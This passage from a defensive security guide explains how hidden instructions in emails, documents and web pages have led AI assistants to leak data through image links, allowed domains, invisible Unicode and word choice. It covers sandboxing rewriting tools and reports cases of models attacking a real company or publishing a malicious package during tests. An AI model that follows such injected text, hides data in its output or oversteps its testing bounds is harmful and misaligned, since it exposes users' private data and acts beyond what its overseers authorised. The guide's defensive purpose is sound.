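The display code sent the request without any tool call from the model, so fetching images belongs on the list of operations the model can trigger, even if the developer thinks of it as part of displaying the output. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, discussed a related attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, and said that attacks of this type had already turned up in "a dozen different products".

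### The Superhuman disclosure

One of the best documented cases involves Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant and had recently acquired Superhuman, an email program, and Coda, a document editor. PromptArmor, a firm that monitors the security of AI products, tested the combined suite and published its findings in January 2026 as *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*.

The attack on Superhuman Mail began with an email that the user never had to open. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the AI retrieved the messages from the last hour, including the attacker's. In that email, the attacker claimed that users must be able to give feedback on the search results and gave the address of a feedback form. The attacker instructed the AI to fill in the form with the contents of the other emails and output the completed address as an image. The researchers used white text on a white background,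 but visible text would have worked just as well in an unopened message.

Superhuman's defence was a Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material. It blocked unknown sites but allowed the domain that hosts both Google Docs and Google Forms. Anyone can create a Google Form and prepare a link that submits an answer as soon as somebody opens it. When the browser fetched the "image", it submitted the user's emails to the attacker's form. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identified the root cause as a policy that allowed a domain that stores whatever data arrives in the address.

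In one response, the AI leaked the full contents of several emails that contained financial, legal and medical information. The researchers also extracted parts of more than 40 emails from a single response.

Superhuman Mail had a second leak through its AI's ability to open web pages, which the AI used to answer questions about, for example, the news. The attacker's text could make the AI add the user's emails to a web address on the attacker's site and open that address. This leak needed neither an image nor an allowed domain. A text-only tool doesn't have this problem because it cannot open web pages.

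PromptArmor reported the flaws on Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman acknowledged the report the same day. On Monday it disabled the vulnerable features, and on Tuesday it released a first fix. Fixes for other parts of the suite followed on 18 December. PromptArmor reported further problems on 5 January, and Superhuman released more fixes on 11 January, the day before publication. PromptArmor ranked this response among the best it had seen, but the work still took just over five weeks.

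Grammarly's document assistant had the same image flaw, but it appeared to process only the active document and the user's queries. An attacker would therefore have needed to get text into a document that also contained something worth stealing, which PromptArmor considered unlikely.

Superhuman Go, the suite's new agent, could read web pages and connect to Gmail, Outlook, the payment service Stripe and other services. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user viewing a page of bad reviews that contained a prompt injection asked whether anything in their email would help answer the reviews. The agent found an email with quarterly financial results and put the figures into the address of a one-pixel image on the attacker's site.

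Two products from the same company had the same bug, but the consequences were very different because one could read far more than the other. This is a reason to limit what a tool can read, even when the developer believes the tool can't leak data.

### Blocking images

The simplest remedy is to display the output as plain text, so that the line of Markdown appears as odd characters, but the developer then loses bold type and headings. Alternatively, the developer can keep the formatting and block all remote images, or all except those from approved sites.

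Approved sites have repeatedly caused security problems. Willison describes a 2025 case in which the business software company Salesforce still allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Security researchers registered the domain and received data about Salesforce users' sales leads.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot that got past two defences. Copilot allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a feature that searches for similar pictures, for which its servers fetch a picture from any address they receive. The attacker put the stolen data into an address on his own site, then placed that address inside a Bing address. The user's browser contacted only Bing, which then passed the data to the attacker's site.

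Copilot's other defence was to wrap its finished answer in code that made the browser treat any image as text. But the browser displayed the answer piece by piece while the model was still writing it, and fetched the image before Copilot wrapped the answer. Varonis recommends cleaning the text when it is displayed.

Microsoft fixed this, but on 3 December Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three new ways to steal data through Copilot, none of which required the user to click anything. One of them again sent an automatically loaded image through Bing, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*. Another used Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot had created. Microsoft's servers processed these files in the background and sent out the confidential data one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened them.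 Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September and November, and the researchers knew of no victims.

Copilot searches a company's mail and files, so these attacks could steal much more than a pasted passage. A rewriting tool is also easier to protect. The model doesn't need to add pictures to rewrite an email, so the developer can block all remote images. If the original passage contains a picture, the host program can put it back from its own copy.

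However, blocking images in the tool's window doesn't stop other programs from loading them. Willison reports a case from May 2026 in which another Microsoft agent could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Sending them couldn't leak anything, but the mail program loaded an email's images when the user opened it. Rewritten text can likewise be harmless in the tool but cause images to load once the user pastes it into a program that formats it. The host program should therefore also remove image code from the text it hands over.

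### Rejecting links that were not in the input

A hidden line in the supplier's email could make the model add a sentence such as "You can view the updated invoice here", with a link to a fake login page. The link sends nothing until somebody clicks on it, but a colleague who receives the rewritten text may trust it more than the original email because it comes from the user.

The host program can defend against this with a few lines of ordinary code that reject any web address in the output that did not appear, character for character, in the input. This reliably stops an address the model assembled from private data, since that address would not be in the input. Anthropic applies a similar rule to Claude's web-fetching tool, which may open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

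When Anthropic introduced the tool, Willison pointed out that the rule has a gap because the input often includes text the attacker wrote. If the hidden line contains the address of the fake login page, that address was in the input and passes the check. The check is therefore much better at stopping leaks than phishing.

Restricting which links a tool can open doesn't stop every leak. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had got around Anthropic's rule limiting which links Claude's fetch tool could open. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site with one link for each letter of the alphabet and claimed that the AI had to spell out its user's name to get in. Claude followed the links letter by letter and revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links found on fetched pages.

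An attacker could adapt this to a rewriting tool. He could hide 16 links in his email, one for each price range, and ask the model to keep only the link that matches the internal note. The remaining link would pass the check, and the supplier would learn the range if the user clicked it or the supplier received it in the reply. A choice among 16 links reveals 4 bits, and a choice among 1,024 reveals 10.

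A stricter check would accept only links that the user could see in the original, and show the full address next to each. The strictest version removes all links from the output and lets the user add them by hand. This adds little work for most emails, but it would be a nuisance for a newsletter with 30 links.

### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters in the world's scripts, also includes characters that don't appear on screen. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes one group, the Tags block, which contains an invisible copy of every printable character on a basic English keyboard. Almost no font displays these copies, but several leading language models have read them as ordinary text and followed instructions written in them.

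Invisible characters can carry messages into and out of the model. An attacker can use them to hide an instruction in the supplier's email, and selecting the text won't reveal it as it would with white text. The model can also use them to hide data in its output. The user would then see an ordinary-looking, polite reply, and the supplier would receive the same reply with the highest acceptable price hidden in it.

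In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often models obey such instructions. He gave five models trivia questions containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer, and collected 8,308 responses. When the models had no tools and no hint that hidden text was present, they obeyed in at most 1.1% of cases.

Access to a tool for running Python code raised the rates sharply, because models could write a short program to decode the characters. Averaged over all the hidden-text conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.8% to 49.2% and GPT-5.2 from 0.1% to 20.6%. Most of the increase depended on hints in the prompt about the hidden characters, which an outsider who controls only an email cannot add. With the tool but no hints, the rates were between 0% and 11%. These models are no longer the newest, and the hidden instructions were mostly harmless, so the exact figures are a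 poor guide to current products. But a tool that cannot run code gives the model fewer ways to read hidden text.

The host program can strip invisible characters from both the input and the output. It can safely remove the whole Tags block from an ordinary email, but removing every invisible character would damage some text. Graves points out that some Indian scripts and many emoji need the zero-width joiner, an invisible character that affects how its neighbours combine. He recommends filtering the specific patterns that carry hidden messages.

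No definitive list of invisible characters exists. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Of these, 130 were invisible in all three, but according to the paper, some of the 130 may show up in other programs or next to other scripts.

Even a perfect character filter would miss a message hidden in the choice of visible words. Researchers have built systems that hide messages by swapping words for suitable alternatives, and a rewriting tool has to choose words to do its job. With an agreed code, 15 choices between two equally polite words could convey any whole number from 0 to 32,767, which is enough for the price in pounds. This is harder than adding invisible characters, because the supplier would have to explain the code in the hidden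 text and the model would have to apply it without mistakes.

### Instructions for the next reader

The person who receives the rewritten email may have an AI agent that reads their mail and can open files and send messages. A hidden line in the original text could make the rewriting tool include an instruction for that agent. The tool can only return text, but the agent could act on the instruction, which now arrives from a colleague's address.

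Graves' results make this more worrying for invisible text. A rewriting model without tools may fail to decode a hidden instruction but still copy it into the output, where an agent that can run code reads it. Stripping the invisible characters prevents this problem.

An instruction in ordinary words is harder to remove, because an email to a colleague is supposed to contain requests. The host program could label its output as material from an outside source, but the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that how a text sounds affects a model more than its label does. The better defence is on the agent's side, for example by giving outside text only to a separate model without tools.

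### A changed account number

The most serious failure may be a single wrong detail in an otherwise excellent rewrite. Suppose the supplier's email reads, "You are three weeks late. Pay the £18,400 to account 31926819 by Friday." Below this, the supplier quotes an older message from a haulage firm. A thief who broke into the firm's mailbox has hidden a line in that message asking any AI that rewrites the email to give the account number as 70482265.

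The user asks for a more polite version to send to a colleague in accounts. The tool returns: "Could you please arrange payment of £18,400 to account 70482265 by Friday? We would be very grateful." The user checks the tone, since that is what they asked the tool to change, and sends the message to the colleague, who pays the thief.

Every sandbox would pass this email, because the tool did exactly what it has permission to do. Most checks on the output would pass it as well:

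| Control | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No file or network access | An attempt to open a file or connection | Passes: the tool returned one string |
| Image blocking | Images from other sites | Passes: there are none |
| Link check | Addresses absent from the input | Passes: there are no links |
| Character filter | Invisible characters in the output | Passes: there are none |
| Check for new numbers | Numbers absent from the input | Passes: the thief's number was in the hidden line |
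| Check for missing numbers | Numbers in the main message that are absent from the output | **Fails: 31926819 has disappeared** |

The last check works here and needs only a few lines of code. But it would miss a swap between two numbers that both belong in the text, such as two suppliers' account numbers in the same email. It would also raise a false alarm whenever the user asks for a shorter version and the model correctly drops a figure.

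The host program can also show the changes and wait for the user to accept them. The user may then catch any kind of error, including ones that no attacker caused. But making an email more polite may change nearly every word, so the new account number would be one highlighted change among dozens. A better display lists changed numbers, names, dates and links separately and requires the user to confirm each one.

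Comparing names and numbers still misses changes of meaning, such as "We may end the contract" becoming "We will end the contract". Only a person who knows what the supplier meant can decide whether that rewrite is acceptable. For payments, the accounts department can add a check that doesn't depend on the text, by phoning the supplier on a number it already has before paying into a new account.

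### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson imagined a customer who gives data to a program that somebody else owns. Even if the program can't reach any of the customer's other data, it can harm him by doing its job badly or by passing the data he gave it to its owner.

Lampson saw no general technical solution to the first problem short of certifying the program. But he noted that a bad result at least leaves the customer with evidence. In the payment example, the company can compare the two emails and see where the account number changed, although by then the money may be gone. A leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the task of running a program so that it cannot send information to anyone except its caller.

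He divided the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can leave data for its owner to collect, such as a file. Legitimate channels exist for another purpose. His example was the bill, which the owner has to see. The service could encode a few bits in it. The rest are covert channels, such as a program's effect on the computer's speed.

All three channels exist when a rewriting tool uses a model on a provider's servers. The provider's logs are a storage channel, a bill based on token count reveals roughly how long the text was, and the timing of the answer is a covert channel. The software around the model can save every passage, even if the model itself retains nothing between requests.

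Lampson's solution required the customer to trust the supervisor, the part of the operating system that controls other programs. It also required that a confined program call only programs that were trusted or also confined. A user can't meet this requirement with a remote model, because the provider controls both the model and the machine it runs on. The user has to rely on the provider's promises about what it stores, remove sensitive details before sending the passage, or run the model locally.

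An eavesdropper on the network is a separate problem. Encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each message, and most chat services send their answers a few tokens at a time. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much this reveals. They recorded the encrypted answers of 28 models to 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing alone.

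*Whisper Leak* (2025) estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This estimate is extrapolated from a much smaller test set, real network traffic is messier, and the test used questions to a chatbot, not rewriting. *NetEcho* (2025) tries to recover the conversation itself by working out the length of each token from the size of the messages.

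McDonald and Bar Or tried three remedies on GPT-4o mini, which proved hard to protect. Adding random padding to each message lowered their classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Mixing in fake messages, which typically doubles or triples the traffic, lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Grouping worked much better for most of the other models they tried. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their services.

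Such partial results fit early research on covert channels. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson as saying that engineers can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels slows the system unreasonably. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding alternative, which is to accept the leak but limit how much information it can carry.

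A rewriting tool can do this more easily than a chatbot. The user can't judge a new version until it is complete, so the provider can send it in a single message and pad it to one of a few standard sizes. An eavesdropper then sees one size and one delay instead of hundreds. The delay still hints at the answer's length, because longer answers take longer to produce. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier research in which the total time of a translation revealed the target language. The provider could hide this by returning every answer after the same fixed time, but then the user would wait as long for one sentence as for a whole page. If the model runs on the user's device, the answer doesn't cross the network, so an eavesdropper there can't time it.

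## How is the absence of file and network access enforced and checked?

A rewriting tool's file and network access depends on four parts of the software around the model: the request sent to the model, the process that handles the text, the operating system's limits on that process, and the code that displays the result. A developer has to address all four. For example, strict limits on the process don't stop the display code from fetching an image on its own.

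### The request

The host program should build every request from a fixed template that contains no tool definitions and leaves the provider's own tools, such as web search, switched off. It should accept only text in reply. If it receives a tool call or a search result, the template is wrong, and it should stop with an error so that someone notices.

The passage goes into the template as data, but a careless developer can insert it incorrectly. Requests usually travel as JSON, a text format that uses quotation marks to show where a piece of text begins and ends. If the host program builds the JSON by joining strings, a passage with the right quotation marks can end its own field early and add another, such as one that turns on web search. A standard JSON library prevents this by encoding the quotation marks, much as parameterised queries protect a database.

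Writing "do not read files" in the system prompt does not disable any code the host program has for opening files. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the host program places before the user's text, so the sentence is only more input for the model. A hidden line in the supplier's email may influence the model more than that sentence does.

Instructions are worth writing because they make some models behave better, but they can only change how often a model tries something, as Anthropic's hacking-test incidents illustrate. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Making it clearer that its surroundings were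 real did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### A worker that only handles text

Besides calling the model, the rewriting component may convert pasted formatting into plain text, strip invisible characters and check the model's answer for changed numbers. This code processes text that an attacker may have written, and a bug in it could let the attacker run their own instructions on the user's computer. The developer can therefore put the code in a separate worker process, a running program with its own memory, which receives text through one pipe and returns text through another.

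Running a tool in a separate process gives no special protection by default, because the process runs under the user's account with the user's ambient authority. Linux, WebAssembly and macOS each offer a way to remove that authority.

### Linux: seccomp

Ordinary programs access the disk and the network through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, such as `open` for a file or `socket` for a network connection. Seccomp, short for "secure computing", is a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a process may make. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, a program in strict mode can make only four: `read`, `write`, `_exit` and `sigreturn`, which resumes the program after it has handled a signal. Any other call terminates the program.

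Strict mode stops the worker from opening files but not from reading files that are already open. If the worker inherits an open password file from the program that started it, it can read the passwords. It can also read its own memory, including any provider key that the starting program copied there. The developer should therefore start the worker as a fresh program without the starting program's settings, close everything except the two pipes, and turn on strict mode before any of the passage arrives.

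Few programs can run in strict mode without changes. The worker can't obtain more memory once it is in strict mode, so it has to reserve enough beforehand. The restriction covers only the thread that requests it, so the worker should have only one. The standard C library ends a program with `exit_group`, which isn't among the four permitted calls, so the kernel kills a worker that exits in the usual way, as it would for any other forbidden call. A hijacked worker can also ignore an ordinary alarm signal, so the program that started it has to enforce its time limit with SIGKILL, which no process can block.

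A program that runs a model locally, with many threads and a graphics processor, needs far more than four calls. For such programs, seccomp has a filter mode that lets the developer supply the rules. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend listing the permitted calls, because a list of forbidden calls goes out of date whenever Linux gains a dangerous new one. Such a list can also miss the second number that some calls have on common PC processors. One filter setting logs a call and then lets it through, which helps a developer identify the calls a program needs, but the filter blocks nothing if the developer forgets to change this setting before release.

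Filters also can't tell one file from another. A program passes a file's name to the kernel as a pointer, a reference to a place in memory, and Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that filters cannot follow pointers. A filter can stop a program from opening any file, which suits a rewriting worker, but it can't limit access to one folder, as an agent might require. The same documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and says developers should combine it with other measures. For example, they can run the worker under its own account in an empty directory.

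### WebAssembly: a module without imports

WebAssembly is a program format first designed for web browsers. A WebAssembly program, called a module, runs inside another program, the runtime, which gives the module a block of memory and keeps it from reaching outside that block. The module cannot make system calls. Wasmtime's *Security* explains that in Wasmtime, one such runtime, a module can use only the outside functions that the host has explicitly linked to it, called imports. A module with no imports therefore has no function it can call to open a file.

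To run a rewriting worker as a module, the host can copy the passage into the module's memory, call a function the module provides, and copy the new text out. The host may be able to open all the user's files, but that does not give the module access to them.

A developer can read a finished WebAssembly program's list of imports without running it. How much the list shows about file and network access depends on the version of WASI, the standard functions through which WebAssembly programs use files, clocks and networks. In the second version, according to WASI's *Security*, each capability is a separate import, so a program without the filesystem import cannot read files. In the first version, programs import functions from one general set, and the files they can reach depend on the access the runtime gives them at start-up, so the developer also has to check the launch settings.

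WASI describes this isolation as stronger than what operating systems typically provide, but it holds only if the runtime is correct. The Bytecode Alliance, the group behind the Wasmtime runtime, published 12 security advisories on one day in April 2026, three times as many as in all of 2025. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) rates two of the flaws as critical because they could let a program escape the sandbox. The team found 11 of the 12 flaws in a three-week search using tools based on language models.

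Three of the flaws were in code that passes strings between components, which a rewriting worker built as a component would use for every passage. The team had written individual tests for both valid and invalid strings, but its fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, checked only that valid strings arrived correctly. One of the critical flaws was in compiler rules that researchers had mathematically proved correct. The rules had since changed, and nobody had updated the proof's model of them. When the team updated the model, verification detected the bug.

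The Bytecode Alliance released fixes with the advisories, and neither critical flaw affected Wasmtime's most heavily used compiler on the most common type of server processor. A developer can reduce the remaining risk by running the WebAssembly runtime inside a process that the operating system also confines, so that an attacker needs a flaw in both the runtime and the operating system's confinement.

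### macOS: entitlements

On a Mac, a developer can turn on App Sandbox, which removes most of a program's powers, and then restore the necessary ones by declaring entitlements. These are mostly yes-or-no settings that become part of the program's code signature. Apple's *Enabling App Sandbox* lists separate entitlements, all "no" by default, for things including outgoing connections, the camera, the address book and files that the user selects. A rewriting worker needs only the entitlement that turns on the sandbox. According to Apple's *App Sandbox*, programs sold through the Mac App Store must use the sandbox, but developers who distribute elsewhere can leave it off.

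A sandboxed program still has a private folder for its own data, where a rewriting tool could keep every passage it receives. If the developer also allows user-selected files, a user who picks a folder gives the program access to nearly everything inside it, including nested folders, as Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* explains. Dragging a file onto the program also grants access to that file.

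The entitlement for outgoing connections covers every address, so it can't limit a program to its model provider. *Playing in the Mac App Sandbox*, a developer's guide, points out that a program containing a web view (an embedded browser window) needs this entitlement even if it displays only local content. A tool that shows its formatted answers in a web view therefore gets network access too. An ordinary text field doesn't require the entitlement.

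Each part of a Mac program has its own entitlements, so a sandboxed program can have a helper with no sandbox. In *Access Unix Socket from App Sandbox*, Quinn, an Apple support engineer, suggests this arrangement to developers who distribute outside the App Store and whose code needs something the sandbox forbids. Anyone checking a product therefore has to check its helpers too. Separate entitlements also let a developer give the rewriting worker fewer powers than the main program. The worker should be a helper with its own settings, because a child process that inherits its parent's sandbox also inherits any network access the parent has.

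### The display code

A hijacked worker can still return any text, so the program that displays the result must treat it as plain characters. On a web page, the developer can insert the text through the browser's `textContent` property, which never interprets it as formatting or images.

Text can do more damage in a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. Sequences of control characters can change the text's colour or move the cursor, but according to the Wasmtime project, some terminals also respond to such sequences by writing files, running commands or inserting text as if the user had typed it. A command-line rewriting tool that prints the model's answer unfiltered could therefore give an attacker the file access that the developer withheld. Wasmtime replaces these sequences with harmless ones when a program's output goes to a terminal.

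Display rules matter more when a tool can also reach files. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that the Microsoft agent whose emails loaded images in the user's inbox could leak a download link that works without a password. A few dozen characters in an image address could then give away an entire document.

### A design with two processes

If the model runs on a provider's servers, a second small process, called the connector here, can hold the provider key and make the connection. The worker shouldn't do this, because it handles the attacker's text. In a word processor, both processes are separate from the editor, which opens and saves the document as before.

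```
CONNECTOR (has the provider key and one connection)
  start a fresh worker with two pipes and nothing else
  send the passage and instruction to the worker
  prompt = text from the worker, at most 50,000 characters
  reply  = provider's answer to:
             fixed address, user's key, fixed model, no tools, prompt
  if the reply contains anything except text: stop with an error
  send the reply to the worker
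  result = text from the worker, at most 50,000 characters
  kill the worker
  return the result as plain text

WORKER (has two pipes)
  reserve memory
  enter strict mode
  read the passage and instruction
  write the finished prompt
  read the reply
  write the cleaned-up reply
  wait for the connector to end the process
```

The worker supplies only the text of the prompt, so an attacker who controls it cannot change the request's address, key or list of tools. The attacker could still make the model write nonsense at the user's expense, or ignore the model and return text of their own choosing. Each request gets a new worker, so a hijacked one never receives the next passage.

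Suppose the supplier's email exploits a bug in the worker's code for pasted formatting, and the attacker wants the password file:

1. The worker reads the email, and the attacker's code takes control of it.
2. The code calls `open` with the location of the password file.
3. The kernel finds that `open` is not one of the four permitted calls and kills the worker without opening the file.
4. The connector, which was waiting for a prompt, finds the pipe closed and reports an error. It has sent nothing to the provider.
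5. The user sees that the rewrite failed. The original email is unchanged.

The attacker can make the rewrite fail every time, but he learns nothing about the passwords. If he only gets the model to output a request for the file, no code acts on the request.

A blocked attempt looks different in other sandboxes, which affects how a developer tests them:

| Sandbox | What happens when the worker tries to open a file | What to inspect beforehand |
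|---|---|---|
| Seccomp strict mode | The kernel kills the worker | The files and data it starts with |
| Seccomp filter | The kernel kills the worker, returns an error, or logs the call and allows it, depending on the setting | The permitted calls and the setting |
| WebAssembly without imports | The module has no function to call | The list of imports |
| macOS sandbox without file entitlements | The call fails, and the system logs a violation | The entitlements of every part of the program |

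The connector remains trusted, and a bug in it could expose the key and the connection. It should therefore be short and have only the file access it needs to obtain the key. If the model runs on the user's device, the developer can omit the network connection.

### Why an allowlist is weaker than no network

An agent that can reach only a few trusted addresses is still less safe than one with no network access. Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026, is an example. It ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, that blocked connections to almost all internet addresses. One of the permitted addresses belonged to Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude.

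Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that text hidden in a document could make the agent send a user's file to this permitted address, but into an attacker's account. The file contained loan figures and partial Social Security numbers, and the user never had to approve the transfer. The allowlist checked the destination address but not whose account would receive the data.

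The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor also used the same flaw, in a different scenario, to get Opus 4.5 to leak customer records, although that model resists prompt injection better. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. Apostol (2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine, in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

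The Google domain that Superhuman allowed had the same weakness. Allowing an address gives the tool access to every service that the server at that address offers any customer, and the server's operator can add services without the tool's developer knowing. A developer who grants no network access doesn't have to work out what those services make possible.

A tool with a remote model needs one permitted address, but the connector limits what the worker can do there. It adds the user's own key to every request and can make only one kind of request, so the worker can't upload a file or choose another account. Anthropic now asks for something similar from outside organisations that run its hacking tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allows the test environment one outside connection, to the model's API, and tells testers to keep the keys outside the environment. Cowork's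 allowlist permitted that same API, and the attacker used his own key, so a developer who copies this arrangement should also reject any key that comes from inside the environment.

### Why developers have to test for absence

A developer can choose the right limits and still leave access open by mistake. Anthropic reported that neither it nor Irregular, the company that built the hacking tests, knew that the machines had a live connection. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. When Anthropic disclosed the other three in July, the two victims it had reached had not noticed anything.

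The prompts falsely said there was no internet access, which may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 took the year shown on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the configuration turns out to be wrong.

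Trying to open a connection from inside the environment takes seconds, and the result doesn't depend on any model's judgment. Searching the records afterwards took Anthropic far more work. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a group of records that included the January incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million records, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no other cases as serious. Some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

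Anthropic's guidance now requires testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. Most rewriting tools don't need the escape test, but having the model read the configuration takes little effort. Configurations change with every update, so a month-old test proves little about the current version.

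A failed attempt to open a file or reach a server is good evidence that the sandbox works only if the attempt would have succeeded without it. If the test file doesn't exist or the test server is down, the attempt fails anyway. A strict-mode worker may be killed for trying to open a file or for exiting normally. The developer should therefore run each test both inside and outside the sandbox, and the attempt has to succeed outside.

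A developer of a rewriting tool can run these checks on every new version:

1. **Request:** Record what the connector sends, and confirm that it contains no tools. Then ask the model to fetch a page from a server the developer controls, and confirm that the server receives no visit.
2. **Files:** From inside the worker, try to open a harmless test file that the user's account can read.
3. **Network:** From inside the worker, try to reach the test server by name and by numerical address, as well as other programs on the same computer. Count a name lookup as a leak, because the name itself can carry data.
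4. **Inheritance:** List the worker's open files and settings at start-up. There should be two pipes and no provider key.
5. **Build:** Read the imports or entitlements in the finished program, including every helper.
6. **Connector:** Have a test worker send text that tries to add a tool, another key or another address, and confirm that the rest of the request stays the same.
7. **Display:** Replace the model's answer with one that contains an image address, a fake tool call and terminal control characters. Confirm that the program shows only text and contacts no server.
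8. **Start-up:** Repeat the file and network tests on the user's computer before the first passage arrives, and refuse to run if either attempt succeeds.

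## How do agents with broad tool access differ, and what do the measurements show?

A rewriting tool still works if its developer removes every tool call. An agent that answers mail or pays bills needs capabilities that an attacker would also want to use, so its developer can't remove them. The agent decides when to use those capabilities while reading text written by strangers.

### The confused deputy

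The danger is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its FORTRAN compiler, which turned users' source code into programs, kept statistics in a file in the system directory, so Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. When a user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

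The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the operating system only checked whether the compiler did. UT Austin's lecture on the case, *The Confused Deputy*, traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The user's permissions covered his own directory, and the system's covered the billing file. The compiler's write request didn't show which permissions it was using. Complete mediation didn't help, because the system checked the write and correctly found that the compiler was allowed to make it.

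Tymshare could have avoided this by having users pass the compiler an open file instead of a name, as the command shell does for `cat`. The user couldn't have opened the billing file, so he couldn't have passed it on.

An agent with broad access can be a confused deputy, as the Tymshare compiler was. If a hidden line in the supplier's email makes the agent request the password file, the operating system allows it as long as the user's account has permission to read that file. The agent is harder to fix than the compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which file name came from the user and could have treated it differently, but a model's tool call carries no reliable record of whose words prompted it.

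### The lethal trifecta

A developer who can't remove every power can at least avoid the worst combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one system all three of the following:

- access to the user's private data
- exposure to text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

An attacker needs all three to steal data without the user's help. Each can look reasonable alone, and a user can combine them by accident, for example by connecting a mailbox one week and a web tool the next. The Superhuman agent that could read both mail and web pages had all three.

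A rewriting tool has access to private data and is exposed to untrusted content whenever someone pastes an internal note next to a supplier's email. It has no way to send that data out as long as the host program displays its output as plain text.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent that passes it can still do serious harm. For example, an agent with a payment tool can lose the user's money if it reads one forged bill, even if it reveals nothing private.

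### Why an agent's minimum is hard to fix in advance

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires, but an agent's job changes with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with Android apps. An app's developer knows what it will do, chooses permissions from Android's list and presents them to the user at installation. Other people can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent starts from a request in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes, so there is no finished program to inspect.

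In one example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The issue is in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code and track bugs. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it needs nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written a policy allowing only those actions before the user typed the request.

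The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs the comment box, so its permissions should change. The host program could clear the conversation and set new permissions from the new request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. If the host program keeps the conversation, it must set the permissions from input that includes text from the issue page, which an attacker may have written.

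The agent may also discover new needs as it works. Issue 745 might depend on another issue, and a good summary would cover both. An agent that opens the second issue is acting on outside text, and so is an agent that falls for a prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the text came from and how much it changes the task. Current agents can't reliably check where text came from, and how much it changes the task is a matter of judgment.

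Even a perfect policy is hard to enforce on a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes, because a click alone doesn't show whether a button posts a comment or deletes a project. One proposed system, ceLLMate, instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, which show what a click does. It relies on the websites' developers to explain what the requests mean.

Christodorescu and colleagues object to having a language model approve each action, because a checker that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden actions still allows 1%, and attackers can search for inputs that get through.

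A rewriting tool avoids these problems. Requests such as "Make this more polite" and "shorten this" need the same permissions, so the developer can write the policy once.

### AgentDojo and the tool filter

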